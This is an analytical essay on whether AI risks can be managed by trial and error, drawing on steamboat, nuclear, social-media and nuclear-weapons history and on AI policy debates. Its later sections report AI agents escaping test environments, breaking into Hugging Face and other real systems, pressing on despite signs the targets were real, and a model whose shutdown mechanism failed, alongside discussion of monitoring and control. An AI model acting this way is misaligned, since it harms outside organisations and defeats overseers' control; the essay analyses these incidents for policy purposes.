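Reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators looked at data the government already had and found more than 15,000 occasions in roughly the previous three years when helicopters and airliners had come too close there.

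### Nuclear power

The worst accident at an American nuclear power station also followed a similar, less serious one. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could be disastrous at higher power, but the warning never reached the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open there, the operators cut the cooling water, and about half the core melted.

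The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and researchers have found no deaths clearly attributable to the release. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission demanded better control rooms, training and emergency plans. Within nine months, the companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share reports of failures. They had a strong motive to do so, because another accident at any plant could close them all. Significant safety events fell from 2.4 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 1997.

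The public backlash against nuclear power lasted longer than the repairs. American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly, so Three Mile Island did not stop nuclear expansion by itself. But the regulator approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the backlash in many countries as a reason to think governments won't compete to be careless with AI, because an accident mostly hurts the country that allows it. Harm from AI agents is less confined to that country, because they can break into computers anywhere.

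Backlash against a technology can also kill people, because a society frightened by an accident may choose something more dangerous. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, mainly because coal plants replaced some of the lost power. Their estimate is good evidence for people who worry about the harm fear can do.

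### Why the same remedy can work in one industry and fail in another

Liability is supposed to make owners careful by making them pay for harm. The 1838 steamboat law imposed heavy liability on owners but achieved little, because an owner whose boat has exploded may have nothing left to pay with. Car makers have factories and profits to lose. For AI, a lawsuit might restrain a large company but would be useless against someone running an open-weight model at home, and even the largest company could not pay for an AI catastrophe.

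Insurance has a similar limit. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it would lose money if one exploded. It could set a sensible price because explosions were frequent and each did limited damage. When companies wanted to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, insurers had no comparable record of accidents and would not cover the worst case, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability. Insurers could probably inspect for and price some everyday AI failures as Hartford did for boilers. But for an AI catastrophe, which might leave nobody alive to make a claim, they have no past cases from which to calculate a premium.

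Inspection and licensing depend on knowing what to look for. Even an honest inspector in 1838 had no agreed test for judging a boiler. By 1852 the research on boilers had been in print for over a decade, and the law could specify a pressure and a thickness of iron. People who want inspectors for advanced AI face the same problem as the inspector in 1838, since a misaligned system could pass existing tests.

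All these remedies needed political support, which usually came after a spectacular disaster. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought legislators responded less to total losses than to "the shock of individual disasters". Gradual harm spread across millions of homes does not produce that kind of shock.

### Social media

Facebook started in 2004, and two decades later researchers were still arguing about how much harm social media does to its users. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society responded slowly mainly because such harms are hard to trace to a cause. If a car's brakes fail, investigators can examine the brakes, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. If a 14-year-old becomes depressed, the cause could be an app, school, family, illness or a mixture of these. They add that people have had more than a century to develop expectations about safe transport.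 Competition made matters worse, because TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on algorithms that choose what users see.

Research on Facebook shows how hard it can be to attribute harm to a technology. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their reported wellbeing improved slightly. But someone who leaves alone still has friends who spend their evenings online, so the experiment could not show what would happen if everyone left. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin got round this by using Facebook's gradual opening to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. They compared students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that didn't, and found that its arrival had worsened mental health. By the time their study came out in 2022, Facebook had billions of users and had changed greatly.

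In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. It acted while scientists still disagreed about the harm, and the ban may have been too late, too drastic or both. Even if the harm proves small and the governments that held off look sensible, society will have learned badly, because for 20 years nobody could say whether a product that billions of people used every day was safe.

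AI companions and tutors could easily follow the same path. If a chatbot encourages one user's delusion, a court can read the transcript, but there is no comparable record when a chatbot makes a million people slightly lonelier. A government could get better evidence by introducing such products in some places before others, as Facebook did without intending an experiment.

### When trial and error works

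The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for learning from harm in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means preventing dangers before they occur, with resilience, which means recovering from them and becoming better prepared. He objected to any rule that forbids a trial until someone proves it can do no harm. He argued that people usually learn how to make something safe by using it, so such a rule also prevents discoveries that would reduce danger. He also argued that money spent on hypothetical dangers is unavailable for dealing with real ones that nobody foresaw.

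The history of steamboats supports Wildavsky's preference for resilience over anticipation. In 1816 no committee could have designed a safe boiler, and a ban on steamboats until one existed would have prevented most of the experience that led to better pumps and gauges. Wildavsky still thought anticipation made sense where people could predict a danger well and knew an effective remedy. The hard case is a danger that people can't predict well and couldn't recover from, where his argument for resilience is much weaker.

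In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol is a clear example. Companies began selling it in 1923, and several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the next year. By the time researchers had established how widely the fumes harmed children, cars, refineries and filling stations relied on it. The United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

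Collingridge advised favouring technologies and decisions that people can reverse when they turn out to be mistaken. A hospital that follows this advice would keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system. A developer that publishes a model's weights, by contrast, can never reverse that decision.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the Three Mile Island accident, thought some systems would keep having accidents however hard people tried to learn from them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he identified two features that make this likely. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the operators didn't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds another part that can fail or confuse people. Perrow concluded that societies should keep and improve air travel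 but abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

The evidence for his view is mixed. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, which suggests that organisations can learn to run such systems better than he expected. But reactors melted down at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Thousands of AI agents trading, writing code and sending one another instructions would fit his description well, because they would interact unpredictably and act faster than people could follow.

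The histories and theories suggest four conditions for learning by trial and error. People must be able to see the failure. They must be able to trace it to a cause. Similar failures must recur, so that people can test a remedy. And enough people and institutions must survive to apply the lesson. The table checks several AI harms against these conditions.

| AI harm | Can people see it? | Can they trace the cause? | Does it recur in similar form? | Can society survive it? |
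|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Yes | Yes, if police disclose the software | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital software that misses sepsis | Only if someone checks its alerts against patients' records | Yes, with access to the data | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Usually, once the money has gone | Rarely to a particular model | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer first jobs for young people | Only in statistics | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
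| AI agents that break into outside computers | Often | Often, from computer logs | Yes, though the agents keep changing | So far |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps only when it is far advanced | With difficulty | Probably not | Yes, but perhaps not reversibly |
| Takeover by a system that had hidden its aims | Not beforehand | Perhaps not in time | No | No |

Trial and error should work at least as well for most present AI harms as it did for boilers. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case here, and anyone who treats every AI failure as a step towards extinction will probably make worse rules for how hospitals and police forces use AI. But ordinary correction might not work for gradual disempowerment or hidden misalignment.

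Several answers in the table depend on policy. Airliner crashes are easier to trace because regulators require aircraft to carry recorders. Outside researchers found the sepsis software's faults because they could compare its alerts with what happened to patients. A law requiring AI companies to record what their agents do, and to give investigators those records after an accident, could move fraud and break-ins closer to the top of the table. It would help less with lost jobs, where the problem is separating AI's effect from everything else that affects hiring.

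The speed of change in AI is also a difficulty. The western steamboat engine had settled into a standard form by the end of the 1830s, and Langlois and colleagues think this helped craftsmen improve it gradually. A lesson from a boat that exploded in 1840 still applied to a boat built in 1850. AI companies replace their leading models several times a year, and a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. If an investigation takes two years, as serious crash investigations sometimes do, its findings may concern a system that nobody uses any more. Investigators would then do better to look for faults in how companies train, test and release models, because these practices change more slowly than the models.

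### The technologies that people survived

People can study the history of a dangerous technology only if it left survivors. Suppose 100 worlds each face ten crises, and each crisis has a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 35 worlds will survive all ten, and the other 65 will have no historians left. Historians in each surviving world could conclude from their own records that their ancestors handled danger well.

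The objection that we can only see histories in which humanity survived does not apply to boilers or cars. No boiler explosion could have ended humanity, so the American record of explosions omits none for that reason. Writers may still choose cases that ended well, so the comparison should include leaded petrol and social media. The objection applies fully to nuclear weapons, the one older technology that people have built in large enough numbers to cause a comparable catastrophe.

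The history of nuclear weapons includes several narrow escapes. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps towards detonation, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. In November 1979 screens at America's warning centre showed a massive Soviet attack, simulated for a training exercise, as if it were real. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signalled that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

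These incidents can support either side. An optimist could point out that something stopped each one, whether a switch, checks against other radar data, or a sceptical officer. A pessimist could answer that a different switch or officer might have failed. The absence of nuclear war can't settle the matter. If the risk had been 1% every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of getting through the following 77 years without a nuclear war would still have been about 46%. Doing so therefore rules out very high annual risks, but we can't tell from it whether the risk was 1% or almost nothing.

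Near misses show that people can learn about a disaster without suffering it. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate quickly. After the false alarm of 1979, the American military moved its tests to a separate site. But that lesson was too narrow to prevent new false warnings of an attack in June 1980, which came from a faulty computer chip.

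Learning from near misses requires someone to notice them, record them and tell others who run similar systems. With AI, a few companies hold much of the evidence. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, another company could see that something had gone wrong. But if an agent tries and fails to escape a laboratory's test environment, outsiders may learn of it only if the laboratory tells them, and the report could embarrass the laboratory or help its rivals. Pilots had similar reasons to keep quiet until 1976, when the regulator gave them some protection from punishment and NASA began to collect their reports.

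## Whether defences in society can stand in for limits on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which is a society's capacity, built in advance, to limit, absorb and recover from harm. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can build or obtain powerful AI through policies such as export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. The choice matters most for dangers that are hard to manage by trial and error, because limits can take effect before the first disaster, but defences may not be properly tested until it happens.

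### Four ways to govern a new technology

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow four approaches to a new technology from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. Suppose a company has built an AI tool that finds flaws in software. Under risk analysis, officials estimate how much damage the tool could do and decide whether to allow it. Under precaution, the company holds it back until someone shows it is safe. Under liability, people may use the tool but must pay for any harm they cause. Under resilience, software makers learn to repair flaws quickly and hospitals practise working without their computers, so an attack does less damage.

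Marchant and Stevens thought risk analysis and precaution suited AI poorly because it is hard to know what a system will do before people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree. Liability works better, but courts may struggle to establish who caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience partly because it doesn't depend on predicting the exact harm. They sort resilience measures into four groups.

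| Group | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protect the free press and fair labour markets | Would still help |
| Building the capacity to respond | Fund research on AI risks; require transparency; hire technical experts in government | Would still help |
| Preparing specific defences | Set up early warning systems; require reports of harmful incidents; protect whistleblowers; encourage defenders to adopt AI | Would still help |
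| Spreading AI, and authority over it, widely | Promote competition and open-weight models; make AI widely available for defence; have several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

The real disagreement is in the last row. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly worried about people who use AI for their own ends, and one protection against such people is to prevent anyone from having much more AI than others. Controlling a superintelligence would instead require a few closely watched developers under central authority. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two aims conflict and that a compromise is unlikely to work. They recommend pursuing the measures in the last row cautiously for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

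That advice fits some of those measures better than others. A government with several AI regulators can merge them in a year if it has to, but it can't recall an open-weight model. Being ready to change course therefore offers little protection if publishing the model was a mistake.

### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would be extremely hard to enforce. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. The cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a state, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep reducing it for everyone else. Criminals can ignore licensing laws. As training needs less computing power, governments would have to monitor more data centres and take increasingly harsh measures to keep AI as scarce as before.

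They also think nonproliferation would create new dangers. If a few companies supplied all powerful AI, thousands of products would share one model and its weaknesses, just as the many computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s shared flaws that let worms spread. Only those companies' employees could study the most advanced systems closely, so fewer people could do safety research. And a country that relied on keeping powerful AI scarce would be unprepared if someone stole a model or discovered a much cheaper way to train one.

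This last danger arises only if the country has neglected its defences, and a government can both limit AI and prepare for the limits to fail. Kapoor and Narayanan give a political answer in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that an American president, acting alone, can restrict a few AI companies, and that it feels satisfying to burden the companies that create the risk. Resilience requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to change what they do. A government that finds this difficult may decide that restricting AI is enough.

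### Extraordinary interventions

The May essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify "extraordinary" government action. Kapoor and Narayanan give that word a more exact meaning by describing three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, without clear evidence that the harm will happen.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
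- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

An intervention does not need all of these features to be extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger the justification Kapoor and Narayanan would require.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the effort to keep nuclear weapons scarce as a precedent. Even partial success has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Governments could enforce the limits only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck for AI.

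The US government tried to restrict encryption software but eventually backed down. Officials feared that the software would let criminals communicate in secret, so they restricted its export, proposed that every product give the government a way in, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Similarly, a 1995 Senate bill would originally have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the public has sometimes accepted new powers, as when dynamite terrorism contributed to the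 growth of FBI surveillance.

Training a leading AI model takes a large data centre full of advanced chips, which few factories can make, so AI at this stage resembles uranium. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can copy them like any other file, and AI becomes more like encryption. Limits therefore have a better chance of working before training than after release. Even after release, the comparison with encryption is imperfect, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that is good at hacking can be used against anyone.

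There is some evidence that a lack of chips slows AI development. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous abilities out of general reach, since publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leaders. But the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in early December, has relied on American chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect in November restricts such access. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. If so, a limit on chips could add months to defenders' head start.

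### What delay can buy

Thompson's (2026) main worry in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* is that AI acquires abilities that even its developers do not foresee. He accepts that arms races between attackers and defenders are normal and have tended to settle into a new balance without destroying the world. But AI might improve itself. Cars also changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He can therefore understand a plan for "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products and services".

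Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he doesn't say what those regulations would be. They ask supporters to explain where the regulations would stop, such as whether the government would ban open-weight models, require its approval for every release, or prevent researchers from moving abroad. Without an answer, they expect demands for regulation to grow each time AI improves, and then to spread to the next powerful digital technology.

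That is a fair question, but Thompson's point about surprise still holds, because specific defences require someone to know what is coming. A hospital can protect its computers against an attack that experts have described, but it can't install a defence against an ability that nobody has predicted. General preparation, such as keeping backups and spare staff, helps with surprises, and so does holding back a new model while people find out what it can do.

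Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They write that voluntary agreements to test models before release could tilt the offence-defence balance by giving defenders time. How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders can prepare. Suppose a bank needs four months to prepare for a new kind of attack and a hospital needs three years. If criminals get the ability immediately, the bank is exposed for four months and the hospital for 36. A six-month delay protects the bank completely but still leaves the hospital exposed for 30 months. Delay alone therefore helps organisations that were already well defended most. It helps hospitals more if software makers use the time to repair products that hospitals run, or if someone pays for hospitals to prepare faster.

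### Cybersecurity in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for a general release. It instead gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the programme as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan call it important but not enough by itself, because schools, power grids and small government agencies also need help. The head start was short. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026), the company released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

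The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence about Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long been far better than people at finding software flaws, and that anyone can download them. Society coped because defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems they were testing. This is one of their best historical arguments, but it is weaker if AI's biggest advance is in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it, whereas knowing how to exploit one is mostly useful to an attacker.

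Progress since then has been rapid. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat a small, weakly defended test network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

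The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A company with alert security staff would probably be harder to attack. But many schools and clinics have no such staff, and at $168 an attempt, an attacker could afford to target a large number of them.

Defenders have made progress too. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to write mathematical proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input within stated limits, and a computer can check that it contains no mistakes. Such proofs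 used to be too expensive for most software. Proving the security of seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years.

The 123 proofs may be the best evidence that AI could eventually favour defence, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw that has been proved not to exist. But some of the proofs cover inputs only up to a set size, and a proof about code can't stop an employee from giving a password to a fraudster. Hospitals would also have to install the verified software, and they are slow to change what they use.

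Safeguards inside a model are hardest to rely on when its weights are open. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase that would otherwise have occurred. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

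So far the damage has been much smaller than these abilities might suggest. At the end of October, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* (2026) that most of the important break-ins had done no major damage because security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried them out, but that people were living on "borrowed time". In November, Google reported the first attackers to automate the whole process, from finding a flaw to using it, according to Coleman's *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages* (2026).

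Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2025 that restricting AI's cybersecurity abilities would be counterproductive unless the offence-defence balance shifted away from defenders. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they called such a shift plausible and thought there was enough evidence to act urgently. They still prefer to strengthen defenders, but their earlier objection to restrictions assumed that defenders had the advantage, so it carries less weight if that advantage is now in doubt.

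For now, neither limits on AI nor defences in society can replace the other in cybersecurity. Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave selected defenders about two months to prepare, which is useful for a large software company but too short to help a county hospital much. Funding the hospital's defences would do more good in the long run, but they would not be ready in time for the models that already exist.

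### Screening orders for DNA

Some safety researchers fear that AI will help someone create a deadly disease. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such a person would need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that society can intervene at each of these points whether or not AI helped. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who is ordering it. In the May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of these orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps.

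Screening is a good example of a defence that interferes very little with ordinary uses of AI. It also resembles nonproliferation more than Narayanan and Kapoor's terms suggest. It controls access to something scarce, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium, and it has the same weakness, because a customer refused by one supplier may find another who doesn't check. But it restricts a dangerous material rather than a general-purpose technology, so few people lose anything by it.

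Recovery is harder in biology than in computing. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, and people can die in the meantime. A resilience policy for biology therefore has to rely heavily on prevention.

### Agents that entered real systems

Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences against criminals to work against misaligned AI as well. The incidents of 2026 were the first serious test of that idea. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to learn how an evaluation was grading them. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

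Anthropic found four incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations while being tested for hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. In July the company said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models appeared to believe everything was simulated.

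In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. Its researchers had rerun the models from points in the records, changing the evidence they were shown. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, generally kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had originally stopped by itself after identifying the systems as real, but it continued in most of the reruns. The company concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing signs that their actions could hurt someone, and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened.

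Another case is hard to blame on a faulty setup, because the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for the test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports other cases, from October, that had little effect on anyone but involved some American government websites.

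### An engineering fault or a warning

These incidents can be understood as engineering faults that companies found and contained. Kapoor and Narayanan report that most cybersecurity practitioners see them as failures to take basic precautions. The experts Hall consulted for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* want tighter oversight instead of panic. This view fits well with that of Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist who has worked on AI since the 1970s. In October he told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that stories of machines rising up to eliminate humanity were "complete and absolute nonsense". He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He says AI agents are another matter, though, and wants the public to discuss nearer problems such as cybersecurity and product liability.

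Good evidence supports the engineering view. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented its four incidents, and that the safeguards in its publicly released Fable 5 model would have blocked the three it has studied in depth. Kapoor and Narayanan also think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien instead read the incidents as a warning, part of a rapid progression from agents that could write software in 2025 to agents that were hacking companies the next summer. Anthropic's own findings also support their reading. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this serious, and it did not discover one of the four incidents, which took place in January, until August. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer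 models still did so about 30% of the time, although this may be because they correctly recognised that they were in a simulation.

Poor isolation explains how the agents reached real systems, and misalignment explains what they did there. Better isolation is enough for tests, which can run on a computer with no outside connection, but it won't work for many commercial agents, which need the internet to book travel or order supplies. The remaining protections are the agents' own good behaviour and whatever monitors them. In October the psychologist and AI critic Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, compared such agents to cars with defective brakes, which manufacturers have to recall until they can fix them.

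Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents as support for their view that AI will develop continuously. The agents misbehaved publicly while they were still far from able to cause serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, so people had a chance to respond. One objection is that the agents to worry about would be those that hide successfully and so go unseen. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing as bad as the four known incidents, which is modest evidence against such hidden misbehaviour. But the company used Claude to do much of the reading, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

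Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test a model. The second mistake matters because their framework places AI's harms mainly in deployment, but Hugging Face hadn't adopted the system that attacked it, and nobody outside OpenAI had been able to judge whether it was safe.

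They propose making companies liable for what their agents do and spending more on controlling agents. They expect an extra dollar to achieve more in control than in alignment research, partly because companies have neglected control techniques that researchers already know about. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, may soon test liability. By Coleman's account, the state alleges that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times and publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents.

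### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI responded by limiting itself. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's highest category of hacking risk. The company also added monitoring that raises the computing cost of the work it covers by about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The same article reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

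On 20 September, about a month after the announcement, another OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism for shutting the model down failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection, including training without live internet access and a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

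The pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work without disaster, which people sometimes doubt. They also show how weak voluntary limits are. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to exempt and when it had done enough, and its first round of improvements didn't prevent the September failure. Nothing required its rivals to stop at the same time.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now want firmer limits on AI development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training the most advanced AI. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promises to work for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable way to pace development, so that safety research has time to catch up.

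A pause of this kind combines the two policies, because it limits AI to give engineers time to build defences. It also avoids Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to burdening people who have done nothing wrong, since a company is responsible for agents that escape from its own tests, even if it isn't responsible for every criminal who misuses its model.

### Limits in law

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' break-ins as soon as that month. Some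 lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers tests like those in which the break-ins occurred, which would put them beyond the law's reach (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September, would go much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) explains that the bill would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development, outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Casar has since called for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

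Kapoor and Narayanan's three criteria help to compare such measures. The answers below are judgements, because they depend on how officials would use each power.

| Measure | Acts before anyone has shown harm? | Restricts people not responsible for harm? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making companies liable for their agents | No | No | No |
| The EU's powers over general-purpose models | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
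| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Yes | No, if Congress passes it |
| An emergency order that blocks a model's release | Usually | Usually | Yes |

Supporters of a ban would reject the test in the first column because, if the first superintelligence could kill everyone, a law that required proof of harm would come too late. Their difficulty is defining the ban precisely enough to stop dangerous systems while allowing useful ones.

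People can also support the same measures for opposite reasons. oliviahelens believes Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong about what AI is, but suspects their policy conclusions may be right. She thinks AI's abnormal power makes it even more important not to slow down defenders while attackers speed up.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, where the two camps agree. Between them, the essays and the 2025 joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors suggest that people on both sides could support:

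- public information about what leading companies are building, with independent audits;
- legal protection for whistleblowers and for outsiders who test AI systems for safety;
- more technical experts in government;
- early warning systems and compulsory reports of serious incidents;
- research on controlling AI agents, and pressure on companies to use the methods that already work;
- stronger defences for critical infrastructure, and better screening of DNA orders;
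- keeping current AI systems away from control of nuclear weapons.

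## How to plan when the odds of catastrophe are disputed

People can support better screening of DNA orders or legal protection for whistleblowers without agreeing on how likely an AI catastrophe is. The odds are harder to ignore when a government considers halting AI development for several years, or when a worker wonders whether to save for old age. In September 2026, The Irish Times asked in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* whether it still made sense to invest in a pension. The answer depends on what investing or not investing can change.

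### When it makes sense to suppose that humanity survives

Decision theorists compare options by their expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its chance of happening. For an option a,

EV(a) = (1 − p(a)) × S(a) + p(a) × D(a)

Here p(a) is the chance of a catastrophe if someone chooses a. S(a) is how well things go if no catastrophe occurs, and D(a) is how well they go if one does.

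Suppose a town is deciding whether to retrain its clerks. Nothing it does about clerks will change the chance of an AI catastrophe, so p is the same for both options. If a catastrophe killed everyone, retrained clerks would be no better off than the others, so D is the same too. The difference between retraining (a) and not retraining (b) is then

EV(a) − EV(b) = (1 − p) × (S(a) − S(b))

Unless catastrophe is certain, the better option is the one that is better if no catastrophe occurs. A councillor who puts the risk at 60% should vote the same way as one who puts it at 1%, although the first has less reason to care about the result. This is the best argument for planning as if humanity will survive, and it doesn't depend on believing that catastrophe is unlikely.

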